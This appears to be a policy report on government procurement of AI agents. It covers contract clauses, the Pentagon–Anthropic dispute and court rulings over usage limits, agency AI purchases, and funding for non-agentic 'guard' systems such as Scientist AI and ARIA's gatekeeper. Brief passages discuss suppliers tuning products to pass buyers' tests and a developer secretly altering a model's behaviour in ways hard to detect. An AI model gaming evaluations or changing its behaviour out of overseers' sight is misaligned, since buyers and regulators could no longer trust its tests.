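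Nineteen people in seven cities are too few to estimate how common the problem is nationally. Cities that agree to discuss their AI purchases may also be better organised than others, so the interviews may understate the problem. The main finding fits the Open Contracting Partnership's research on free pilots and additions to existing contracts. A city that gets an agent in either way has no bids to compare and may have no one responsible for checking the agent.

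GSA's final clause partly addresses this by expressly covering document and productivity tools. But it applies to an existing contract only if both sides amend the contract, and it doesn't apply to state and city governments that buy outside GSA's contracts.

Buyers also need expertise, because a right to test is of little use to a buyer that has no tests. Zava recommends that a buyer keep its own test cases and its own method of judging the answers, and run the cases on the old and new models before accepting a replacement. Someone has to maintain these cases, and a supplier that has seen them can tune its product to pass. The March draft guarded against such tuning by treating the government's tests as government data, which the government had no duty to disclose.

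Buyers also have trouble getting suppliers to do what the contract requires, particularly when the supplier depends on another company. If that company controls when a model is retired, GSA's clause requires the contractor only to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on 30 November. A contractor that used the full five days would have told its government customer on 7 October, leaving 54 days to test and adapt to the new model. That is longer than the clause's minimum, but Anthropic set the date, and neither the contractor nor the customer could have changed it.

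The power to suspend a product is weaker in practice than on paper. If staff depend on the product, suspending it stops their work too, and a supplier that knows this can delay repairs. An agency that pays the $1 introductory price under OneGov also has almost no payment to withhold. Large suppliers can threaten to leave. During the comment period on GSA's June draft, companies warned that they might look for government business outside GSA's contracts.

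Better timing would help with several of these problems. Zava suggests using a pilot to make the supplier demonstrate each right, for example by running the buyer's tests on the actual product and producing a sample record of an agent's actions. If the supplier cannot do so, the buyer can still decline to buy. The Open Contracting Partnership's advice to tie payment to tested functionality would keep pressure on the supplier after the contract is signed. Neither remedy works for free pilots unless the buyer treats them as purchases and applies its conditions before staff begin to rely on the product.

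Small buyers can also share the work. San José, California, launched the GovAI Coalition in 2023, which gives local governments common contract terms and a standard fact sheet for suppliers to complete. A supplier may ignore one city's questions but answer them once for hundreds of customers. The coalition could easily add the number of model calls, tools and permissions to the fact sheet. Governments could also share test results, so that a city without technical staff could rely on a larger city's tests if both used the same version of the system and the same settings.

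To control agentic features added through updates to existing software, a city would need a list of the AI products it already uses and a term in each contract requiring suppliers to leave new agentic features switched off until the city approves them. The term would be a small burden on suppliers, since they could still offer the features to other customers. It would also give city staff time to decide whether they wanted an agent before one started work.

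## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

While GSA was drafting its AI clause in early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop the last two limits on how the military could use its models. The dispute is a rare example of a frontier developer responding to a demand from a very large public buyer. However, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, while a purchase condition for non-agentic AI would add some.

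### Two limits in a $200 million contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

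In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

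Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also thought that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

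The Pentagon argued that a commander has to know in advance that a model will do what an operation requires, and that the government, not a supplier, should decide whether a lawful operation goes ahead. Officials said Anthropic had proposed in December that they call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, which would be little use to an officer with minutes to act. They also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told them the company had no objection to that use, but by then they had reason to wonder whether it would object to a later one.

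### The ultimatum and the orders that followed

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

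The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March and then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

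Civilian agencies began to act within hours. GSA withdrew Claude from its AI service for other agencies, and the Department of Health and Human Services told staff it would disable Claude. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on an FDA contract, although the limits on weapons and surveillance presumably made little difference to that work.

### Why two courts disagreed

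Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The Northern District of California, a federal trial court, heard the challenge to the designation under the older law and to the orders of 27 February. Only the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit does not review trial courts in California, so both rulings stand.

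| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "subvert" a system | Sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
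| Result | Designation and wider orders unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon work lawful |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the older law is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier is not an adversary under that law for openly insisting on its contract terms. The government's evidence had also weakened during the case. A Pentagon official had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the company showed that it cannot access a model after the military installs it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

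Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech. In the Pentagon's risk memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael was also negotiating the contract, and the day after the designation he emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin found that hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

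In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit went the other way and upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the majority read "manipulate" and "deny" in their plain senses, which require no bad motive. The majority's test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The company trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also thought the president and the Secretary of War should weigh such risks.

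On free speech, the majority looked at the order of events. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the term. This is good evidence that the refusal led to the exclusion. It does not explain why Hegseth also banned contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, but that order was not before the D.C. Circuit.

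Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's reasoning, a contractor becomes a security risk as soon as it is willing to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. Morse bases this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

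### The revenue at risk

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, or about 0.7 per cent of its annual revenue rate in February. The greater threat was to its sales to companies that work for the military. Anthropic told the federal court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures, if fully enforced, would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. Its finance chief had warned that it could lose "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly maximum. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns.

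Anthropic took this risk to keep two restrictions, although removing them would have cost it almost nothing because the model would not have had to change. A supplier that considered only the cost of compliance and the public revenue at stake would have agreed. Anthropic said that agreeing would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", although it may also have feared losing staff or private customers. Thresholds based on revenue are poor predictors of a developer's response when it has strong views about the condition. This could occasionally help a buyer of non-agentic AI, because a developer worried about autonomous systems might accept a condition that lost it money.

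Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. The government cited the company's growth in the spring as evidence that the designation had done no real harm to its reputation. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures on 26 March, so the ban on contractors' unrelated business had been in force for only about a month.

But the exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause it, describing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Anthropic's growth is good evidence that it could manage without most of the Pentagon's business, but not that it could have coped if every defence contractor had dropped it.

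Anthropic was more cautious with investors. Its prospectus warned of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. These warnings are not forecasts, since companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

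The prospectus also describes a regulator quickly changing what all of Anthropic's customers could use, whereas the Pentagon's threats failed to get two limits removed from a contract. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions, and the models became available again.

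### What rival developers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The California order does not include the deal's terms, but OpenAI presumably accepted some version of "any lawful use", since Hegseth had required it in every AI contract. The deal reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to staff. This is not a neutral description, since OpenAI had just won business at Anthropic's expense. But some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

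Claude was hard to replace even though the Pentagon had other suppliers. The Pentagon needed months to move its work to other models, and parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos in April, and news outlets reported at about that time that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. A government department's threat to stop buying from a supplier is less convincing when other parts of the government want that supplier's products.

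The Pentagon could count on Anthropic's rivals because accepting "any lawful use" was a small concession that let them sell a replacement for Claude for more purposes. A buyer of non-agentic AI could not count on rivals in the same way, because a ban on agency would give every frontier developer a reason to refuse.

The Pentagon's demand also concerned agency fairly directly. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes how Claude could be set up to identify a military target, determine that the conditions for an attack are met and launch the strike. Anthropic wanted to limit such autonomy, while the Pentagon wanted the freedom to allow it. If governments gain more influence over AI design, defence departments are likely to use it too, and they may ask for the opposite of what a health agency wants.

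### A limit in a contract and a limit in a model

Anthropic limits Claude by training it to follow certain principles and refuse some tasks, running safeguards that can intervene during use, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. The dispute began with the usage policy. On military systems, Anthropic cannot see how people use Claude or stop a prohibited use, so its two limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. If the company had dropped them, the Pentagon could have kept using the same model.

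Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a purchase condition for non-agentic AI, because that condition would require a different product. Anthropic has also staked an unusual amount on safety, and the quarrel was partly political, so another developer might have given in to the same threat.

A case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, is closer to a request about design. In 2025 the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work, and the federal court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied. National security agencies already had a separate version, Claude Gov. Anthropic was evidently willing to adapt its product for public customers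 without changing the commercial version, although these adaptations made the model refuse less.

The Pentagon's staff and cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone installs it, and the installed model cannot change by itself. Government lawyers still argued in court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour in advance and that the change might be hard to detect. Lin found no reason to think that the company would do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But such changes can be hard to detect, and a health agency would face the same difficulty if it relied on tests alone to enforce a condition on the training objective.

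### How far a condition can reach through contractors

Hegseth's order of 27 February covered everything that military contractors bought from Anthropic, including products for their private business. Lin called this a "secondary boycott", and the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

The appeal ruling does not restore the boycott. The 2018 law lets an agency bar a supplier from its contracts and from subcontracts in which the supplier's product helps do the agency's work, but it does not cover contractors' other business. The older law has a similar limit. In March the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the relevant clauses cover only the performance of certain defence contracts. Government lawyers later confirmed in court that contractors would not lose Pentagon work for using Claude elsewhere,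 according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*.

Under these laws, a purchase condition can therefore apply to suppliers throughout the supply chain, but only to their work for the government. Congress can extend such conditions to a company's other work. In 2018 it barred agencies from contracting with companies that rely on equipment from Huawei and certain other Chinese manufacturers, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the contract. A similar law against AI agents would affect far more companies.

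The D.C. Circuit's decision makes it easier to exclude a supplier from the public part of the chain. If the decision survives the request for a rehearing, an agency can treat restrictions that a supplier openly insists on as a security risk. A future government might try to use the same power against developers that refused to supply non-agentic AI. That government would have to determine in writing that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. A health agency buying a screening tool would struggle to do that. The law also concerns what a person might do to a product, so it is poorly suited to the danger that an agent might do harm without anyone tampering with it.

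The same reasoning could hurt companies that sell restricted AI. The majority counted the limits that Anthropic had trained into Claude as a reason for the exclusion, and a non-agentic model has limits throughout its design. A buyer that ordered such a model would have little reason to object to its limits. But if the Pentagon bought one and later wanted it to act on its own, a supplier that refused to change it might be excluded as Anthropic was. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in its request for a rehearing, saying that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

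Contractors may also give up more than the law requires. By July some had been asked to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. Mayer Brown (2026) suggested that those who planned to keep using Claude outside Pentagon work explain why that use fell outside the request. After the appeal ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to assess whether to stop using the products entirely. A company with one computer system for all its projects might find it cheaper to drop Claude than to keep it out of a few of them. It might also worry about its next bid because, as Lin pointed out, the Pentagon could quietly pass over companies that kept using Claude.

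A procurement condition against using agents on public work could also reduce their use in private work, for the same reasons. The effect would probably be smaller, because a contractor that drops Claude can buy another company's agent, while one that drops all agents has to do the work some other way.

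## What health agencies, national laboratories and defence departments buy now

The FDA has offered AI agents to all its staff since 1 December 2025 (Mendez, 2025, *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*), even though a health regulator seems a likelier customer for limited AI than the Pentagon. It also buys software that only predicts. In April 2026 it placed a three-year, $3.0 million order with the consultancy Deloitte for "Predict And Prior Notice Analytics" (HigherGov, 2026, contract database). The order's name appears to refer to PREDICT, the FDA's system for scoring imported goods by risk so that inspectors know which shipments to examine.

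Public bodies have bought narrow predictive tools for years. General non-agentic AI would instead be a single system that answers questions in many fields, as a chatbot does, but pursues no goals. The purchases below include narrow predictors and agents.

| Buyer and date | Product | Known value | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, April 2026 | Analysis of import risks | $3.0 million, all committed | Narrow predictor |
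| English health service, 2023 | Tools that read chest X-rays and CT scans | £21 million | Narrow predictor |
| US Air Force, 2025 | Forecasts of which aircraft parts will fail | Ceiling raised to $450 million | Narrow predictor |
| Pentagon, 2025 | Prototypes from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Ceiling of $200 million each | Largely agents |
| British government, January 2026 | Assistant for users of public services | None announced | Agent |

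### What American agencies report

American civilian agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries, including 447 from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), 367 from Veterans Affairs and 340 from the Department of Energy, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. An entry can be a tool for one clinic or an assistant for a whole department, so the counts are a poor guide to spending.

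Generative AI, which produces text or images, still made up a minority of AI uses in 2024. GAO counted 27 generative uses out of 228 at Veterans Affairs, 26 out of 79 at the Department of Energy, and 116 out of 271 at HHS. Many of the non-generative uses presumably involve classifying, detecting or forecasting something. But generative uses at HHS rose from seven in 2023 to 116 in 2024.

Agents are newer still. The federal government reported only a handful in 2024, and they made up a small part of the HHS list in 2025, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60 per cent of all uses with a known status were pilots or had not yet started, so the inventory is better evidence of what agencies want to try than of what they rely on.

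### Agents at health agencies

The FDA's AI uses rose by 148 per cent between fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. The agency's main assistant, Elsa, launched in mid-2025 to answer questions and write summaries, and the FDA says more than 70 per cent of staff had used it by December. That month, the agency added optional agents that can plan and carry out several steps in a product review or an inspection. A spokesperson called the tool "exploratory" and said the agents do not make regulatory decisions, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*.

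In May 2026 the FDA released a version of Elsa with custom agents and began connecting it to a platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and submissions. Staff previously had to find and upload documents themselves. A bounded system could also save them this work if it had permission to read the files for one application and draft a summary, but not to send anything or start another task. The FDA would lose little by accepting these limits, since it already leaves the decisions to people. If it banned agents completely, reviewers would have to go back to moving material between systems themselves.

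The FDA also states that its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and outputs. If they do, the agents save much less time than they seem to. Partial checking can let mistakes through, and some reviewers reported that the first version of Elsa invented studies.

In a pilot closer to the drug review, the CDC is trying OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches for sources over many steps and writes a report. FedScoop cites an internal study in which 94 per cent of prompts led to "successful, high-quality reports", most of them within 30 minutes. That figure does not measure how many relevant studies the reports missed, which matters most when the subject is whether a drug works. A screening tool that only answers questions could replace just one stage of this work.

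### Diagnostic tools that only classify or measure

Hospitals can already choose from a large range of non-agentic AI. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI-based medical devices, up from 1,430 at the end of 2025. Radiology has more of them than any other field, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). A typical product examines a scan and marks a possible tumour or bleed. Most of the devices do not use generative AI.

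The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, reported 215 high-impact uses of AI in 2025, more than any other agency. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which counted 174 in an earlier list, describes one that uses computer vision to measure wounds. Another entry, a security product that detects unusual behaviour and has "automated enforcement", shows that a narrow tool can also act.

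The English health service's £21 million for AI tools was mainly meant to help find lung cancer sooner. In June 2025, about a third of the hospital trusts involved were still not using the tools on patients, so even a narrow product can take years to come into use.

Many diagnostic tools would meet a strict condition on the training objective, because their developers trained them only to match known diagnoses. They have no agency because the job is a single prediction, so a hospital that buys one has not rejected agents. The size of this market is good evidence that hospitals will pay for AI without agency when a prediction is all they need, but weak evidence that they would choose a general predictor over an agent for work with many steps.

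### Why hospitals might prefer less autonomy

Regulation may give hospitals and their suppliers a reason to avoid agents. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative medical devices, which ranks them by the harm a wrong output could do and by how independently they act. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The FDA suggests it could ask for more evidence as the risk rises. A product that only gives a probability might then be cheaper to bring to market than one that orders treatment.

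Agents are also harder to validate. A hospital can test a classifier on 1,000 old scans with known diagnoses. An agent that makes ten decisions in a row, with three options each time, can take 59,049 routes through a single case, and old records show only what happened on the route the doctors took.

Results from simpler systems are also easier to reproduce. If a classifier always gives the same result for the same input, version and settings, a hospital can rerun it when a patient disputes a diagnosis. An agent that searches the web may find different pages a week later, so the hospital would have to save everything the agent saw.

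Liability rules could favour or discourage non-agentic design. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers urged the FDA in October 2026 to make technology companies responsible for generative devices. If doctors are responsible for a mistake, they have reason to want output they can easily check. If developers are responsible, they have reason to limit what their products can do, but hospitals have less reason to be careful about what they buy.

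The FDA has not yet turned any of this into policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had already made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain.

The FDA's final policy could also help agents, because the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. That would reduce the advantage of products that are easy to test in advance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports ranking devices by independence and consequences, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage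 investment. The Chamber's members include developers of general models.

Under one FDA idea, developers could voluntarily file information about a general model with the agency, and device makers could refer to that information in their own applications. This could help buyers who want to know how a supplier trained its model, because a developer that would never open its records to one hospital might open them to a regulator that many customers rely on. But the FDA's example of what to file is a model card, a short description of a model and its uses, and an auditor would need far more than that to check a training objective.

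### Too few staff to do the work, or to watch the agents

An agency with too few employees has a reason to want agents, because a predictor that needs a person to take the next step after each result is less useful when that person's job is vacant. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, when it was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the effect on drug companies. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wants HHS to do "a lot more with less".

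But staff shortages have also led agencies to buy products that mostly answer questions or draft text. The HHS Office for Civil Rights gave shortages as the reason for two pilots, neither of which, as described, requires an agent. In one, investigators use ChatGPT to explain legal concepts and look for patterns in court rulings. In the other, staff use Microsoft's Copilot to write to the public more quickly.

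Narrow predictors can save a lot of labour too. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. This cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, and the radiologists found more cancers. The saving was large because the AI helped with the main task. The carvedilol screener saved only about 5 per cent of a traditional review's hours.

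Staff shortages also make AI agents harder to supervise. Brookings counted only 160 federal advertisements since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risk controls. An agency that cannot document its controls on a classifier is unlikely to have staff available to monitor each step an agent takes.

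### The Genesis Mission and the national laboratories

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up American science with AI, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, runs it. The order calls for a shared platform where researchers can train scientific models and create agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It also tells the department to review which laboratories have robots that can run experiments under AI direction. A ban on agents would therefore conflict with the order.

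In December 2025 the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. These describe planned cooperation but do not commit the department to buy anything. Google DeepMind offered all the laboratories its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. It planned to add AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. A laboratory can therefore get both agents and narrow predictors from the same supplier.

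Some scientific work needs a system that acts. At DIII-D, a fusion research facility that the department funds in San Diego, researchers trained a model to predict when the plasma, the hot gas inside the machine, would become unstable. It could give up to 300 milliseconds' warning. A person takes about 250 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal, so the researchers connected the predictor to a controller that adjusts the heating and the plasma's shape. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning and acts without human approval, but it can change only a few settings on one machine. A strict condition on the training objective would exclude it, and the facility would lose a useful control system without becoming noticeably safer.

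Scientists would lose less by having a person approve each step when the work is slower. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried about 350 recipes for making new materials in 17 days, or about 20 a day. A chemist who took five minutes to approve each recipe would spend less than two hours a day doing so. The robot could continue overnight if the chemist approved a batch in the evening, although it could not change its plan after a surprising result. Other chemists later disputed how many of the A-Lab's materials were new, so more human checking might have been worth the time.

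### Defence departments

The Pentagon explicitly asked for agents. When it announced its awards to frontier developers in July 2025, it said they would help it "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". But OpenAI's award started with just under $2 million, which was 1 per cent of its ceiling and less than the FDA committed to import analytics. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made agents a priority for battle management and office work. It also required the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic refused.

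The armed forces spend heavily on prediction. The US Air Force has raised its spending ceiling for C3 AI's software from $100 million to $450 million. The software uses aircraft data to forecast failures so that mechanics can replace parts early. An agent could also order the part and book the repair, but so could a bounded system with a spending limit. The Air Force would lose very little by keeping a mechanic in charge.

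Military planning is harder to divide in this way. Thunderforge, a project the Pentagon started with Scale AI in 2025, uses agents to help staff draft plans and test them in simulations. A general predictor could estimate each plan's chance of success, but officers would have to write the plans and rerun the simulations after every change. They might examine five plans in a day, while agents could examine hundreds. A bounded system with access only to the simulator would keep most of that speed and could not give orders to real forces.

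The case for agents is strongest when a person cannot respond in time or be reached at all. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, for example, a drone that only sends predictions to its operator is useless. And if one side's air defences fire within a second while the other side waits 20 seconds for approval, the slower side may lose aircraft or people. A defence department is therefore unlikely to accept a ban on agency unless it believes its rivals will accept one too.

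The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban AI agents. Senior officials can permit a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack, if it passes a review. The directive concerns weapons, so it does not limit agents that arrange supplies or write reports.

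### A British agent for jobseekers

In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, its website for public services, starting with help for people looking for work. The assistant was meant to guide each user through several steps and remember earlier conversations, and users would control what it kept. In late 2024 the government had begun a trial of a simpler product, GOV.UK Chat, with up to 15,000 business users. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from official guidance.

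Either product could serve a person who knows what to ask. The agent would be more useful to someone who does not know which benefits or training courses exist, or who gives up halfway through a form. A bounded assistant could still help that person by suggesting the next step and drafting the form, as long as the person checks and submits it. With the assistant, the government would give up work that an agent could do while the user was away, such as watching for vacancies and applying for them, but it would avoid having to sort out a false benefit claim that an agent had submitted in someone's name.

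### No sign of a tender for general non-agentic AI

None of these purchases and programmes requires a general AI system that is non-agentic by design, and no such requirement appears in published accounts of the federal inventory. This is limited evidence about demand, because an inventory lists what agencies use, and nobody yet sells a finished Scientist AI. Agencies might also request much the same thing in a tender under another name, such as "decision support" or "read-only assistant".

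Agencies use general products in ways that are not agentic, or only slightly so. Government Executive reports that versions of Copilot accounted for 102 uses in the 2025 inventory, and much of what Copilot does is draft and summarise. But there is no sign that agencies chose it because they wanted a non-agentic tool. In less than a year, the FDA's Elsa went from an assistant that answered questions to one with custom agents, which suggests that agencies may not place much value on non-agentic design.

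Hospitals may be the best first customers for a general predictor. A hospital that now buys separate products for lung scans and fractures might prefer a single system that gives reliable probabilities for both and stays at the lowest level of the FDA's scale. To compete, the predictor would have to match specialised tools that have already passed the FDA's tests.

Government buyers of AI agents might also buy non-agentic AI, because LawZero intends its first products to guard other AI systems. The FDA could use a predictor to check whether an agent's next step might expose a company's confidential data, and a national laboratory could use one to check a planned experiment for hazards. These buyers would buy non-agentic AI to use more agents, so their orders would give frontier developers no reason to stop making agents.

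## Public funding for non-agentic AI before there is a product to buy

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million) for LawZero to develop Scientist AI. Nobody sells such a system yet, so the money pays for research. LawZero had raised a little over US$35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025), so the new funding could be about six times that amount.

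### What Canada and Germany offered LawZero

The offer followed months of preparation. In February, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that Ottawa had also promised its backing before anyone named a sum.

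Press reports give only the two countries' combined total. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) calls the money an investment, but LawZero is a nonprofit with no shares to sell, so a grant or a repayable contribution seems more likely. LawZero may also receive less than the full amount. It announced a commitment of "up to" C$300 million, although Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, writes that it has secured that sum.

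LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and obtain a large computing system. Fortin (2026) reports in *ALL IN 2026* that part of that system will be in Canada, in partnership with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero hopes to use Scientist AI to guard other advanced models, help with scientific discovery and study the risks of AI.

The reports mention no conditions on the design and no promise by either government to buy the result. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, did say at the conference that billions of people "would love to have this version of AI". But he was describing the models of Cohere and Aleph Alpha, two companies that had just announced a merger, according to Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears*.

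Both governments also want to depend less on foreign technology. Canada's AI minister said the money would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and Bengio hopes that Scientist AI will give middle powers more influence. A capable Canadian AI agent could serve the same purpose, so the funding is weak evidence that either government wants non-agentic AI for its own offices.

### Britain's plan for a gatekeeper

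ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, started a similar project in 2024, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would check what other AI systems proposed to do. Researchers would write a mathematical model of an AI's surroundings and state which outcomes were unacceptable. The AI would then have to supply a proof that its plan kept the risk of those outcomes below a set limit.

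Suppose an AI proposes a way to balance an electricity grid. The gatekeeper would release the plan only if the proof showed that the chance of a blackout was below, say, one in a million. The guarantee would be only as good as the model of the grid. If the model left out storms, a valid proof would not cover the plan's effects during a storm.

ARIA intended to give £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, to one new organisation for the machine learning work. It dropped that plan in late 2025 because general frontier models were improving so fast that a specialised laboratory looked less useful, and put more effort into the mathematical tools for writing and checking specifications. By then the programme had produced theory, software and early applications, but no working gatekeeper.

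LawZero could also find that frontier models overtake it, but it has a better reason than ARIA to continue. A proof is valid whoever writes it, so ARIA could let a frontier agent write the proofs without any loss of safety. Scientist AI is supposed to be safe because of how LawZero trains it, so a model that another developer trained to please users can't replace it. Bengio was also the scientific director of Safeguarded AI, so the British and Canadian decisions to fund guards of this kind are not fully independent endorsements of the idea.

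### Grants with conditions on the design

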